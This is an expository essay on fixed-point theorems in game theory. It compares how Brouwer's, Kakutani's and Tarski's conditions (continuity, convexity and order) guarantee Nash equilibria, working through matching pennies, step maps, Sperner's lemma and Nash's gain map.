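# Brouwer, Kakutani and Tarski compared: continuity, convexity and order as conditions for equilibrium in games

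## Best responses, fixed points and the structure of strategy spaces

A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. It is the central solution concept of non-cooperative game theory, which studies players who act independently and do not form coalitions. Some games have one equilibrium, some have many and some have none. Anyone who wants to use the concept for a whole class of games, such as auctions or markets with a few large firms, therefore has to show that games in the class have an equilibrium.

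Most existence proofs describe an equilibrium as a fixed point, a point that a map sends to itself, and then apply a theorem which guarantees that the map has one. The theorems of L. E. J. Brouwer and Shizuo Kakutani use the geometry of the set of strategies, while Alfred Tarski's uses only its order. John Nash's existence proofs were geometric. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, relied on Kakutani's theorem, and Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, replaced that argument with one that starts directly from Brouwer's. Order-based methods entered game theory later, through work by Donald Topkis in 1978 and 1979 that Xavier Vives, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed for economics. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), a survey of that tradition, contrasts these methods with classic convex analysis. One attraction of the order-based methods is that payoffs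 need not be quasiconcave, as Vives (1990) showed. Roughly, this means that the actions that give a player at least some chosen payoff may have gaps between them.

### Games and best responses

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) define a strategic game in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* by its players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over action profiles, which are lists of one action per player. A payoff function uᵢ represents player i's preferences numerically. Each player chooses once, without knowing what the others choose. A single action is also called a pure strategy, to distinguish it from the randomised strategies introduced below.

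Write a for a profile, aᵢ for player i's part of it and a₋ᵢ for everyone else's part. A profile a* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every action aᵢ that i could take,

uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ).

The definition is static, so it does not describe how the players would arrive at a*. It also does not rule out that two of them could do better by changing their strategies together.

Now hold the others' actions a₋ᵢ constant and collect the actions that give player i the highest payoff. These are i's best responses, and Bᵢ(a₋ᵢ) is the set of them. The best-response map B does this for all players at once:

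B(a) = B₁(a₋₁) × B₂(a₋₂) × … × Bₙ(a₋ₙ).

A player may have several equally good replies, so B is in general a set-valued map, or correspondence, which assigns a set of points to each point. A fixed point of a set-valued map is a point that belongs to its own image, a ∈ B(a). If every image has exactly one member, the map is an ordinary function f and the condition becomes f(a) = a.

The Nash equilibria are exactly the fixed points of B. This follows directly from the definitions. If a* is an equilibrium, then no action gives player i a higher payoff against a*₋ᵢ than a*ᵢ does, so a*ᵢ belongs to Bᵢ(a*₋ᵢ). This holds for every player, so a* ∈ B(a*). Conversely, if a* ∈ B(a*), then each a*ᵢ is a best response to a*₋ᵢ, so the inequality above holds and a* is an equilibrium. Nash used this formulation from the start. He said that one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the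 first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second, and he defined an equilibrium point as a profile that counters itself.

In a game from Osborne and Rubinstein, two people work on a joint project and choose effort levels of zero or more. Player i's payoff is aᵢ(c + aⱼ) − aᵢ², where aⱼ is the partner's effort and c is a positive constant. The derivative with respect to aᵢ is c + aⱼ − 2aᵢ, which is zero at aᵢ = ½(c + aⱼ), so each player has a single best response. The best-response map B sends (a₁, a₂) to (½(c + a₂), ½(c + a₁)). It sends (0, 0) to (c/2, c/2), and its only fixed point is (c, c). Subtracting one fixed-point equation from the other gives a₁ − a₂ = −½(a₁ − a₂), so the two efforts are equal, and then both must be c.

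The images of B can also be empty. Suppose two firms sell the same good at unit cost c, buyers go to the cheaper firm, and no buyer pays more than 1. When a rival's price is strictly between c and 1, a firm has no best response, because it wants to charge slightly less, but for every slightly lower price there is another, closer to the rival's, that earns more. The game still has an equilibrium, in which both firms charge c. Equilibria are still the fixed points of B when some images are empty, but the theorems that guarantee fixed points require nonempty images.

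### Matching pennies

The standard example of a game without an equilibrium in pure strategies is matching pennies. In the version that Osborne (2004) uses in *Nash Equilibrium*, two people each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, player 2 pays player 1 a dollar. If they differ, player 1 pays player 2. The payoffs, with player 1's listed first, are:

| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
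|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1: Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

When both coins show heads, player 1 is already playing a best reply, but player 2 would rather show tails, so B sends (Heads, Heads) to (Heads, Tails). Player 1 then prefers tails, which gives (Tails, Tails). Player 2 responds by switching to heads, which gives (Tails, Heads), and player 1 then switches back to heads, which returns the pair to (Heads, Heads). B therefore cycles through all four profiles. At each profile, the player who loses the dollar switches, and since one player always loses, no profile is fixed.

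Nash's existence theorem avoids this problem by enlarging the strategy sets to include mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over a player's actions. Players compare mixed strategies by expected payoff. Let player 1 show heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Player 1's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and player 2's is the negative of that. Player 1's best response is p = 1 if q is above ½ and p = 0 if q is below ½. If q is exactly ½, every p earns zero, so every p from 0 to 1 is a best response. Player 2's best response is q = 0 if p is above ½, q = 1 if p is below ½, and any q from 0 to 1 if p is exactly ½.

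No equilibrium has q above ½, because player 1 would then choose p = 1, to which the only best reply is q = 0. A similar argument rules out q below ½. That leaves q = ½, which is a best reply only to p = ½, so the only equilibrium is the fixed point (½, ½). Osborne and Rubinstein interpret such an equilibrium as describing two large populations, with one player drawn at random from each. Half of each population always shows heads, half always shows tails, and no individual has a reason to change.

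### Distance and convexity

Mixing replaced two isolated actions, heads and tails, with a line segment. We need some terms for the structure of a set, starting with geometric ones, to explain the effect of this change.

A set in Euclidean space is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points, and bounded if it fits inside some ball. A set with both properties is compact. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so that along with x and y it contains tx + (1 − t)y for every t from 0 to 1. A function f is continuous if f(xₙ) approaches f(x) whenever xₙ approaches x. For set-valued maps the corresponding property is a closed graph: if xₙ approaches x, and points yₙ in F(xₙ) approach y, then y is in F(x). Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, called this upper semi-continuity. (Later texts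 often speak of upper hemicontinuity, which amounts to the same thing on a compact set when the values of the map are closed.)

The interval [0,1] is compact and convex. Without its endpoints it is still convex but no longer compact, since the sequence ½, ⅓, ¼, … converges to 0, which is not in the interval. The set {0,1,2} is compact but not convex, since ½ lies between 0 and 1 and is not in the set. Every function on {0,1,2} is continuous, because any convergent sequence in the set is eventually constant.

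A player's mixed strategies always form a convex set. With three actions, a mixed strategy is a triple (p₁, p₂, p₃) of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the set of all such triples is a triangle whose corners are the three pure strategies. If two triples are averaged with weights t and 1 − t, the entries of the result are non-negative and sum to t + (1 − t) = 1, so the average is also a mixed strategy. For example, the point halfway between (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½) is (½, ¼, ¼). The triangle is also closed and bounded. For any finite number of actions, the set of mixed strategies is a simplex, and Nash treated a profile of mixed strategies as a point in the product of the players' simplices, which is also convex.

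### Order

We can also use order instead of distances to compare the elements of a set. A partial order is a relation ≤ such that x ≤ x for every x, x ≤ y and y ≤ x together imply x = y, and x ≤ y and y ≤ z together imply x ≤ z. It is called "partial" because some pairs may be incomparable. Strategy profiles are usually ordered coordinate by coordinate, so x ≤ y if each player's action in x is at most that player's action in y. If two players each choose from {0,1,2}, then (0, 1) is below (1, 1), while (0, 2) and (1, 1) are incomparable.

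Incomparable elements may still have common bounds. The join of two elements is their least upper bound, and the meet is their greatest lower bound. For profiles of numbers, these are the coordinatewise maximum and minimum (Yildiz 2024, *Supermodular Games*). For example, (0, 2) and (1, 1) have join (1, 2) and meet (0, 1). A lattice is a partially ordered set in which every pair has a join and a meet. In a complete lattice, every subset, even an infinite one, has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Since this includes the whole set, a complete lattice has a least and a greatest element.

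Every non-empty finite lattice is complete, including {0,1,2}. The interval [0,1] is also complete, because every subset of it has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound in the interval. A lattice can be incomplete because it lacks an endpoint or because it has a less obvious gap. For example, in the set of rational numbers from 0 to 1, the numbers whose square is less than ½ have no least upper bound, because the only candidate, the square root of ½, is irrational.

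A map is monotone if it preserves order, so that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). Tarski (1955) calls such maps "increasing" in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, and Yildiz calls them "isotone". A monotone map may be constant over long stretches, and it may jump, but only upward.

The interval [0,1] is both convex and ordered, while {0,1,2} is ordered but not convex. The triangle of probabilities over three actions is convex, but no two different points in it are comparable coordinate by coordinate, because raising one probability means lowering another. A useful order on mixed strategies must therefore come from another source, usually an order on the actions.

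If tails ranks below heads for both players in matching pennies, the four pure profiles form a complete lattice with (Tails, Tails) at the bottom and (Heads, Heads) at the top. The best-response map sends the bottom to (Tails, Heads) and the top to (Heads, Tails). These are incomparable, so the map is not monotone, and the game meets Tarski's lattice condition but not his monotonicity condition.

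### Three maps of the unit interval

Three maps from [0,1] to itself are enough to separate the theorems, and they serve as test cases from here on.

| Map | Rule | Fixed points | Continuous | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward step | ¼ for x below ½, ¾ from ½ on | ¼ and ¾ | no | yes |
| Downward step | ¾ for x below ½, ¼ from ½ on | none | no | no |
| Reflection | 1 − x | ½ | yes | no |

On a graph, a map's fixed points are where it meets the diagonal y = x. The upward step meets the diagonal once on each flat piece, and the reflection crosses it in the middle. The downward step is above the diagonal to the left of ½, jumps across it at ½ and stays below it from there on, so it has no fixed point.

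The fixed points of each of these maps correspond to the equilibria of a game. For any map f from [0,1] to itself, let player 1's payoff be −(a₁ − f(a₂))² and player 2's be −(a₂ − a₁)². Player 1's only best response is f(a₂), and player 2's is to copy player 1. An equilibrium then needs a₂ = a₁ and a₁ = f(a₁), so the equilibria correspond one for one to the fixed points of f. With the downward step, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies for much the same reason as matching pennies, since player 2 wants to match player 1's action and player 1 wants to avoid a match.

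If both players in a symmetric game have the same best-response function f, a fixed point x of f gives the equilibrium (x, x), but the game may also have equilibria in which the players act differently. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with the reflection. Each player's payoff is −|1 − a₁ − a₂|, so each player's best response is 1 minus the other's action, and every pair (x, 1 − x) is an equilibrium, though only (½, ½) is symmetric. If both players instead respond by the downward step, no symmetric equilibrium exists, but (¼, ¾) and (¾, ¼) are equilibria because ¼ and ¾ are best responses to each other. These two numbers are also the fixed points of the upward step, which is the downward step applied twice. The downward step's lack of a fixed point therefore rules out an equilibrium in the game in which one player copies, but not in every game in which the step appears as a response.

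Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for every continuous function from a compact convex set to itself. Of the three maps, it applies only to the reflection. Kakutani's theorem extends this to set-valued maps with a closed graph and non-empty convex values. As Kakutani remarked, Brouwer's theorem is the special case in which every value is a single point, so Kakutani's theorem also applies to the reflection, but it applies to neither step. Tarski's theorem guarantees a fixed point for every monotone map from a complete lattice to itself, and it applies only to the upward step.

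The downward step from ¾ to ¼ at x = ½ has no fixed point, so all three theorems must exclude it. Brouwer's theorem excludes it because it is discontinuous. Kakutani's excludes it because its graph is not closed. The value stays at ¾ as x rises towards ½, but is ¼ at ½ itself. Tarski's theorem allows upward jumps, but excludes this step because it goes down.

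## Brouwer: a continuous function on a compact convex set

Brouwer published his fixed-point theorem in 1911. It states that if K is a nonempty compact convex set in Euclidean space and f is a continuous function from K to K, then f(x) = x for some x in K. The theorem gives no formula for x, and there may be more than one.

The theorem is easy to prove on the interval [0,1]. Since f takes values between 0 and 1, the difference f(x) − x is zero or more at x = 0 and zero or less at x = 1. The difference is continuous, so it must equal zero at some x, and that x is a fixed point. This argument doesn't work in a triangle, because f can move a point in any direction in the plane and not just up or down. The usual elementary proof there relies on Sperner's lemma, a counting argument that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash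 Equilibria*, start from this lemma and prove Nash's theorem.

### Sperner's lemma

Sperner's lemma concerns a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3, cut into small triangles that meet only at corners or along whole edges. Every corner of every small triangle has a label, 1, 2 or 3. Corner i of the large triangle must have label i, and a point on the side between corners i and j must have label i or j. Points in the interior can have any label. The lemma is that an odd number of the small triangles have all three labels, so at least one does.

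To prove it, we treat each small triangle as a room and each edge whose ends are labelled 1 and 2 as a door. Doors to the outside can only be on the side between corners 1 and 2, since no other side has both labels. The labels along that side start with 1 and end with 2, so they switch an odd number of times. Each switch is a door, so the number of outside doors is odd. A room with all three labels has one door, a room with labels 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two, and any other room has none.

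A walk begins by entering through an outside door. It stops if the room has all three labels. Otherwise the room has exactly one other door, and the walk continues through it. The walk never enters the same room twice, because that room would need a third door. There are finitely many rooms, so the walk ends either in a fully labelled room or back outside, through a different door from the one where it began. Walks that end outside pair up the outside doors they use. Since the number of outside doors is odd, an odd number of them lead to fully labelled rooms. Any other fully labelled rooms come in pairs, because a walk that starts in one of them ends in another of them, so the total number of fully labelled rooms is odd.

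In higher dimensions the rooms are small simplices, and the doors are their faces whose vertices carry every label except the last. The lemma in one dimension lower implies that the number of outside doors is odd.

### From labels to a fixed point

Write the points of the triangle as triples (x₁, x₂, x₃) of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so that corner 1 is (1, 0, 0). Let f be a continuous function from the triangle to itself. Label each point x with a coordinate i that is positive at x and that f does not raise:

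xᵢ > 0 and fᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ.

Such a coordinate always exists, because if f raised every positive coordinate of x, the coordinates of f(x) would add up to more than 1. The labels also satisfy Sperner's conditions. Only the first coordinate is positive at corner 1, so its label is 1. On the side between corners 1 and 2, the third coordinate is zero, so label 3 cannot occur there.

For example, let f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₂, x₃, x₁), which rotates the triangle by a third of a turn and fixes only the centre, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Cut the triangle into four by joining the midpoints of its sides. The midpoint (½, ½, 0) goes to (½, 0, ½). Its first coordinate stays the same and its second falls, so either 1 or 2 is a valid label. If we always choose the coordinate that falls, the midpoints (½, ½, 0), (0, ½, ½) and (½, 0, ½) get labels 2, 3 and 1. The middle triangle is then the only one with all three labels. The walk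 enters the room at corner 1 through the door between that corner and (½, ½, 0), then goes into the middle room.

If we give (½, ½, 0) the label 1 instead, the only fully labelled triangle is the one at corner 2, which does not contain the fixed point. A fully labelled triangle therefore only approximates a fixed point. For each coordinate, the triangle has a different corner where f does not raise that coordinate, but a fixed point requires all three conditions to hold at the same point.

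To find a fixed point, we cut the triangle more and more finely, so that the widths of the small triangles shrink to zero, and choose a fully labelled triangle from each subdivision. Because the large triangle is compact, some subsequence of these triangles converges to a point z in it. Their corners all converge to z, including the ones with label 1, where f₁(x) ≤ x₁, so f₁(z) ≤ z₁ by continuity. The same argument works for the other two coordinates. The coordinates of z and of f(z) both add up to 1, so none of the inequalities can be strict, and f(z) = z.

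The counting argument alone does not prove the theorem, as Minagawa (2025) shows in *On the (in)equivalence of Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Sperner's lemma* with an example on the rational numbers from 1 to 2. Let f(x) be 2 when x is below √2 and 1 when x is above it. This function is continuous at every rational number in the set, because it jumps only at √2, and it has no fixed point. Sperner's lemma still holds, so on any finite grid of rational points from 1 to 2, the labels switch somewhere. As the grid gets finer, the location of the switch approaches √2, which is not in the set. Minagawa points out that the proof of Brouwer's theorem uses the completeness of the real numbers as well as the lemma, although many authors call the two results equivalent because each has a proof that uses the other. The one-dimensional theorem could even serve as the axiom of completeness, he notes.

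*Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of every step from finite counting to Nash equilibrium. The proof takes 4,768 lines of Lean 4, a language for formal proofs. It replaces Sperner's lemma with a theorem by Herbert Scarf, which also has rooms, doors and an odd count but does not require cutting up the simplex. Scarf's theorem applies to the grid of points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/l, with a separate ordering of the grid for each coordinate. If the simplex has n coordinates, any two points in the same room differ by less than 2(n + 1)/l in each coordinate. The rooms therefore shrink as l grows, and compactness and continuity finish the proof as before.

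### What happens without each hypothesis

A ring, such as the set of points in the plane between 1 and 2 units from the origin, is compact but not convex. A quarter turn about the origin is continuous and moves every point of the ring. It fixes only the origin, which is in the hole. The full disc includes the origin, so the same rotation has a fixed point there.

The set (0,1] is convex and bounded but not closed, and the function x/2 maps it to itself without a fixed point, because the only solution of x = x/2 is 0, which is not in the set. Points near 0 move arbitrarily little, so some are almost fixed, but these converge to 0. The real line is convex and closed but not bounded, and x + 1 has no fixed point there. This function moves every point by 1, so no point is even almost fixed.

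The downward step function equals ¾ for x < ½ and ¼ for x ≥ ½. Its domain is compact and convex, but the last part of the proof fails because the function is not continuous. The function raises points to the left of ½ and lowers points from ½ on, so the points found on finer and finer grids converge to ½. If the function were continuous, the points on the left would give f(½) ≥ ½, but f(½) = ¼. Removing ½ from the interval would make the function continuous, but the remaining set is neither closed nor convex.

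### Convexity and holes

The proof above was for a simplex, but a mixed-strategy profile is a point in a product of simplices. For two players with two actions each, the product is a square. Jiang and Leyton-Brown deal with this by deforming one shape into the other. To deform the square into a triangle, we can place a small copy of the square inside the triangle, choose a point inside the square, and stretch the square along each ray from that point until its edge reaches the edge of the triangle. This stretching is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so it is a homeomorphism. The same construction works for any two compact convex sets of the same dimension.

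If Brouwer's theorem holds for a simplex, it also holds for any set K homeomorphic to that simplex. Suppose h is a homeomorphism from the simplex to K, and f is a continuous function from K to K. Applying h, then f, then the inverse of h gives a continuous function from the simplex to itself, which has a fixed point z. Therefore f(h(z)) = h(z), so h(z) is a fixed point of f.

This argument does not require K to be convex. A bowl is not convex, but one could flatten a clay bowl into a disc without tearing it or joining parts together, so every continuous function from the bowl to itself has a fixed point. A cup with a handle has a hole, and no such deformation turns it into a ball. Convexity is a convenient condition because it ensures that a set has no holes, is easy to check, and always holds for sets of mixed strategies.

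"No holes" is only a rough guide to whether every continuous function from a compact set to itself has a fixed point. A set is star-shaped if it has a point p such that the straight segment from p to every other point lies in the set. One can shrink such a set to p along these segments, so it has no holes in any ordinary sense. Yet R. H. Bing found a continuous function without a fixed point on a compact star-shaped cone constructed by R. J. Knill.

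Cheng, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *An Extension and Refinement of the Brouwer-Schauder-Tychonoff Fixed Point Theorem*, work out how much of the theorem is left for star-shaped sets. They measure convexity by a number α, the largest fraction to which one can shrink the convex hull of the set towards p and still fit it inside the set. If α is positive, then either p is a fixed point or there is a point x with

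f(x) = p + (x − p)/α.

For a convex set, α is 1 and the equation reduces to f(x) = x. If α is ½, the equation means only that f sends some point to a point twice as far from p, in the same direction.

### Klee's converse

For a compact set in Euclidean space, convexity is sufficient but not necessary for every continuous function from the set to itself to have a fixed point. Compactness, however, is necessary if the set is convex. This is a special case of a theorem in Klee's *Some topological properties of convex sets* (1955).

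The functions x/2 and x + 1 can be adapted to show that every non-compact convex set K in Euclidean space has a continuous function to itself with no fixed point. If K is not closed, let q be a limit point outside K. For a suitable point x in K, the segment from x to q lies in K except for q itself. The function sends each point y of K to the point on this segment whose distance from q is half of y's, or to x if the segment is too short. Every point moves nearer to q, so none is fixed. If K is closed but unbounded, it contains a half-line starting at some point x. The function then sends each y to the point on the half-line that is one unit further from x than y is, so again no point is fixed.

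Klee's own argument also starts from a ray, which may be curved. Dobrowolski and Marciszewski (1997), in *Rays and the Fixed Point Property in Noncompact Spaces*, describe the argument as very elementary. One finds a ray inside the non-compact set, maps the whole set continuously onto the ray, and then pushes everything along it. They extended the result to all metric linear spaces. The restriction to metric spaces matters, although Cheng and colleagues omit it when they state Klee's theorem. In a non-metrizable space, Dobrowolski and Marciszewski constructed a non-compact convex set on which every continuous self-map has a fixed point. This exception does not affect finite games, whose sets of mixed strategies lie in Euclidean space.

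Compactness is still needed if continuity is strengthened to the Lipschitz condition. A function is Lipschitz if it stretches distances by at most some constant factor, and the two functions in the Euclidean proof are Lipschitz. Lin and Sternfeld (1985), in *Convex sets with the lipschitz fixed point property are compact*, proved that if every Lipschitz function from a closed convex set in a normed space to itself has a fixed point, then the set is compact. They also found, in Euclidean terms, that an unbounded convex set has a Lipschitz self-map that moves every point by at least some fixed distance, as x + 1 does. On a bounded convex set, even one that lacks some of its limit points, every Lipschitz self-map moves some points by arbitrarily small distances, as x/2 does.

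In *"Lion-Man" and the Fixed Point Property*, López-Acedo, Nicolae and Piątek (2017) study a pursuit game whose outcome depends on the same rays. A lion and a man take turns moving, each by at most the same distance, and the lion always moves straight towards the man. On a closed convex set in Euclidean space, the lion is certain to close the gap, at least in the limit, exactly when the set is compact. If it is not compact, the man can run along a ray and keep the lion the same distance behind him.

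Klee's theorem is about all the continuous functions on a set, so a particular game can still have an equilibrium when its strategy set is not compact. In the joint-project game, effort has no upper limit, but (c, c) is an equilibrium. We can apply Brouwer's theorem once we find a compact part of the strategy set that the best-response map sends into itself. The best response to an effort aⱼ is ½(c + aⱼ), so if both efforts are at most some M ≥ c, both best responses are too. The map therefore sends the square [0,M] × [0,M] into itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point there.

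### Nash's gain map

In most finite games the best-response map is not a continuous function, even with mixed strategies. In 1951 Nash avoided this problem by applying Brouwer's theorem to a different map with the same fixed points. He called this proof "a considerable improvement" on his 1950 proof, which used Kakutani's theorem.

Let p(a) be the probability with which a player chooses action a. While the others' strategies stay the same, let gain(a) be the player's expected payoff from playing a for certain, minus the expected payoff from p. The map replaces p by

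p′(a) = (p(a) + max(0, gain(a))) / (1 + Σ_b max(0, gain(b))),

where the sum is over all of the player's actions. It does this for all players at once. Actions that would have done better than the current mixture gain weight, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics of the Nash Map*, accordingly call it a "better response map", since it moves each player towards improvements but not all the way to a best response.

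The map is continuous because expected payoffs are polynomials in the players' probabilities, replacing negative gains with zero preserves continuity, and the denominator is never less than 1. The set of mixed profiles is compact and convex, so by Brouwer's theorem the map has a fixed point.

The fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria. In an equilibrium no action has a positive gain, so the map changes nothing. Conversely, suppose that a profile is fixed. A player's expected payoff is an average over the actions that the player uses, and these cannot all be better than their own average. So at least one action a with p(a) > 0 has no positive gain, and for this action the formula reduces to p(a) divided by the denominator. Since the profile is fixed, the result must equal p(a), so the denominator is 1. This means that no pure action would improve the player's payoff, and therefore no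 mixture would either. The same holds for every player, so the profile is an equilibrium.

In matching pennies, suppose that both players show heads. Player 1, who wants to match, earns 1 and would earn −1 from tails, so player 1's strategy stays the same. Player 2 earns −1 and would earn 1 from tails, which is a gain of 2. Player 2's new probabilities are

heads: (1 + 0)/(1 + 2) = ⅓, tails: (0 + 2)/(1 + 2) = ⅔.

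The best-response map would have sent player 2 all the way to tails. At the equilibrium (½, ½), either action gives a player the same payoff as the mixture, so all the gains are zero and the profile is a fixed point.

Applying the map repeatedly does not lead to this equilibrium. If p and q are the two players' probabilities of heads, (p, q) goes from (1, 1) to (1, ⅓), then to (⅗, ⅕) and then to about (0.35, 0.19), starting a path around the centre. With x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, the equilibrium is at (0, 0). Near it, the map sends (x, y) approximately to (x + y, y − x), which turns the point by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by √2, so nearby profiles spiral outwards. Kitchens, Becker and colleagues (2008), in *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*, place matching pennies in an "elliptic" class, one of three types of behaviour they find for two-player games with two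 strategies each. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that players who keep adjusting in this way would reach it.

Nash also used the map to prove that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium. If all players are in the same position, this means an equilibrium in which they all use the same mixed strategy. When they start with the same mixture, they have the same gains, so the map gives them all the same new mixture. The profiles in which all players use the same mixture form a compact convex set, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point in it.

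### Slopes and ties

Nash's proof covers any finite number of players with any finite number of actions, and it has no condition on how one player's best response changes with another's strategy. In matching pennies, player 1's best-response probability of heads rises with player 2's probability of heads, while player 2's falls as player 1's rises. Swapping the names of heads and tails for one player just reverses these roles. No naming of the actions makes both responses rise, so an argument that requires rising responses does not apply. Brouwer's theorem has no such requirement, so it also covers the downward-sloping reflection 1 − x for pure strategies on an interval.

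Despite this generality, the theorem applies only to a single-valued continuous function, and best responses rarely form one. Jiang and Leyton-Brown observe that a player in a finite game has either a single best response, which is then a pure strategy, or infinitely many. If two actions are both best, so is every mixture of them. If a player has exactly one best response to every mixed profile of the others, that response is always one of finitely many pure actions. A continuous function on a convex set cannot jump from one isolated point to another, so the response must be the same action throughout. Brouwer's theorem therefore applies directly to the best-response map of a finite game only if every player has an action that is strictly best whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the equilibrium is then obvious without any theorem.

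The gain map avoids the problem of ties, but it relies on special features of finite games with mixed strategies. It adds up gains over a finite list of actions, and the proof that its fixed points are equilibria uses the fact that a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs from pure ones. A firm that chooses a single price from an interval has neither a finite list of actions nor a mixture to average over. If several prices are best for the firm, choosing one of them by some rule may produce a best-response function that jumps. In matching pennies, player 1's best-response function jumps at q = ½ whichever of the equally good replies we pick. Kakutani's theorem applies to the whole set of best responses, so we don't have to pick one.

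## Kakutani: a set-valued map with convex values

Kakutani's theorem concerns a nonempty compact convex set K in Euclidean space and a set-valued map F that assigns to each point of K a nonempty convex subset of K. If the graph of F, the set of all pairs (x, y) with y in F(x), is closed, then some x belongs to F(x). Debreu (1975) traced the theorem to a lemma that John von Neumann proved in 1937 for a model of economic growth. Debreu wrote that Kakutani's reformulation became "the most powerful tool for proofs of existence in economics".

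Many textbooks replace the closed-graph condition with upper hemicontinuity and closed values. F is upper hemicontinuous if, for every x and every open set V that contains F(x), the images of all points close enough to x also lie in V. The image can therefore shrink suddenly as we move away from x, but it cannot suddenly include points far from F(x).

The two versions agree because K is compact. Suppose first that the graph is closed but F is not upper hemicontinuous at x. Then there are an open set V containing F(x), points xₙ converging to x, and points yₙ in F(xₙ) that lie outside V. By compactness, some subsequence of the yₙ converges to a point y, which is also outside V because V is open. But y is in F(x) because the graph is closed, and F(x) lies inside V, a contradiction. Conversely, suppose F is upper hemicontinuous with closed values, xₙ converges to x, and points yₙ in F(xₙ) converge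 to y. If y were not in F(x), it would be a positive distance d from that closed set. F(xₙ) would eventually lie within d/2 of F(x), so the yₙ could not converge to y.

Without compactness, the versions differ. On the real line, the function that equals 1/x for x ≠ 0 and 0 at x = 0 has a closed graph but isn't continuous. The graph is closed because |1/x| grows without bound as x approaches 0, so the function's values there can't converge to any number other than 0.

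### Filling in the downward step

The graph of the downward step is not closed, because it lacks the limit point (½, ¾). We can close it by enlarging the image of ½ to either the two-point set {¼, ¾} or the whole interval [¼, ¾].

| Image of ½ | Closed graph | Convex values | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| {¼} | no | yes | none |
| {¼, ¾} | yes | no | none |
| [¼, ¾] | yes | yes | ½ |

A set-valued map on [0, 1] that sends every point below ½ to ¾ and every point above ½ to ¼ can have a fixed point only at ½. If its value there is the two-point set {¼, ¾}, the graph is closed, but there is no fixed point because the set does not contain ½. Replacing that set with the whole interval [¼, ¾], which is convex, makes ½ a fixed point.

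The map in the first row is single-valued, but a graph can also fail to be closed when the images are large. Let F(x) be the interval (x, 1] for x below 1, and let F(1) be {0}. Every image is nonempty and convex, but no point belongs to its own image. For x below 1, the image contains points arbitrarily close to x but not x itself.

A set-valued map F from K to itself with nonempty convex values also has a fixed point if it is lower semicontinuous, even if its graph is not closed. Lower semicontinuity means that whenever y is in F(x) and xₙ converges to x, there are points yₙ in F(xₙ) that converge to y. *A Ky Fan minimax inequality for quasiequilibria on finite dimensional spaces* (2017) proves this by combining Brouwer's theorem with one by Ernest Michael. Michael's theorem provides a continuous selection, a continuous function f with f(x) in F(x) for every x, and Brouwer's theorem provides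 a fixed point of f. For example, if F(x) is [0,1] everywhere except at ½, where it is {¼}, the graph is not closed, but the constant function ¼ is a continuous selection.

The filled step has a closed graph but no continuous selection, because any selection must jump at ½. Best responses often behave the same way. A player is indifferent at one point and has a strict preference on either side of it, so the set of best responses is large at that point and small nearby. Proofs about games therefore usually rely on the closed graph rather than a continuous selection.

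### From Brouwer's theorem to Kakutani's

Since there may be no continuous function inside F, Kakutani applied Brouwer's theorem to continuous functions near F. Suppose that K is a triangle and cut it into small triangles. For each corner v of a small triangle, choose any point of F(v) as its image. Then extend this choice linearly, so that a weighted average of three corners goes to the same weighted average of their images. The result is a continuous function from K to itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point x. If x lies in the small triangle with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃, whose chosen images are y₁, y₂ and y₃, then

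x = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + λ₃v₃ = λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃

for some non-negative weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ that add up to 1.

As we cut K into smaller and smaller triangles, compactness gives a subsequence along which the fixed points converge to a limit x*, and the chosen images yᵢ and the weights also converge. The corners v₁, v₂ and v₃ converge to x* too, because the triangles around the fixed points shrink. Each yᵢ is in F(vᵢ) and F has a closed graph, so the limit of each yᵢ is in F(x*). By the equation above, x* is a weighted average of these three limits. F(x*) is convex, so it contains x*.

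The filled step shows the proof at work. Cut [0,1] into n equal pieces, with n even so that ½ is a grid point, and choose ¾ as the image of ½. The approximating function is ¾ up to ½, falls in a straight line to ¼ at the next grid point, and stays there. It crosses the diagonal at

x = ½ + 1/(2n + 4),

which is 0.625 for n = 2, about 0.542 for n = 10, and ½ in the limit. The weights on the two images ¾ and ¼ both converge to ½, and the average of ¾ and ¼ is indeed ½. The step with only two values at ½ allows the same choices, so it has the same approximating functions and the same limit. The argument breaks down only in its last line, since ½ is the average of ¾ and ¼ but is neither of them.

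For a compact convex set K that is not a simplex, Kakutani enclosed K in a simplex and used a continuous function r that sends every point of the simplex into K and leaves points of K unchanged. One such function sends each point to the nearest point of K. The map x ↦ F(r(x)) has a fixed point by the argument above. If x is a fixed point, it lies in F(r(x)), which is a subset of K, so r(x) = x and x belongs to F(x).

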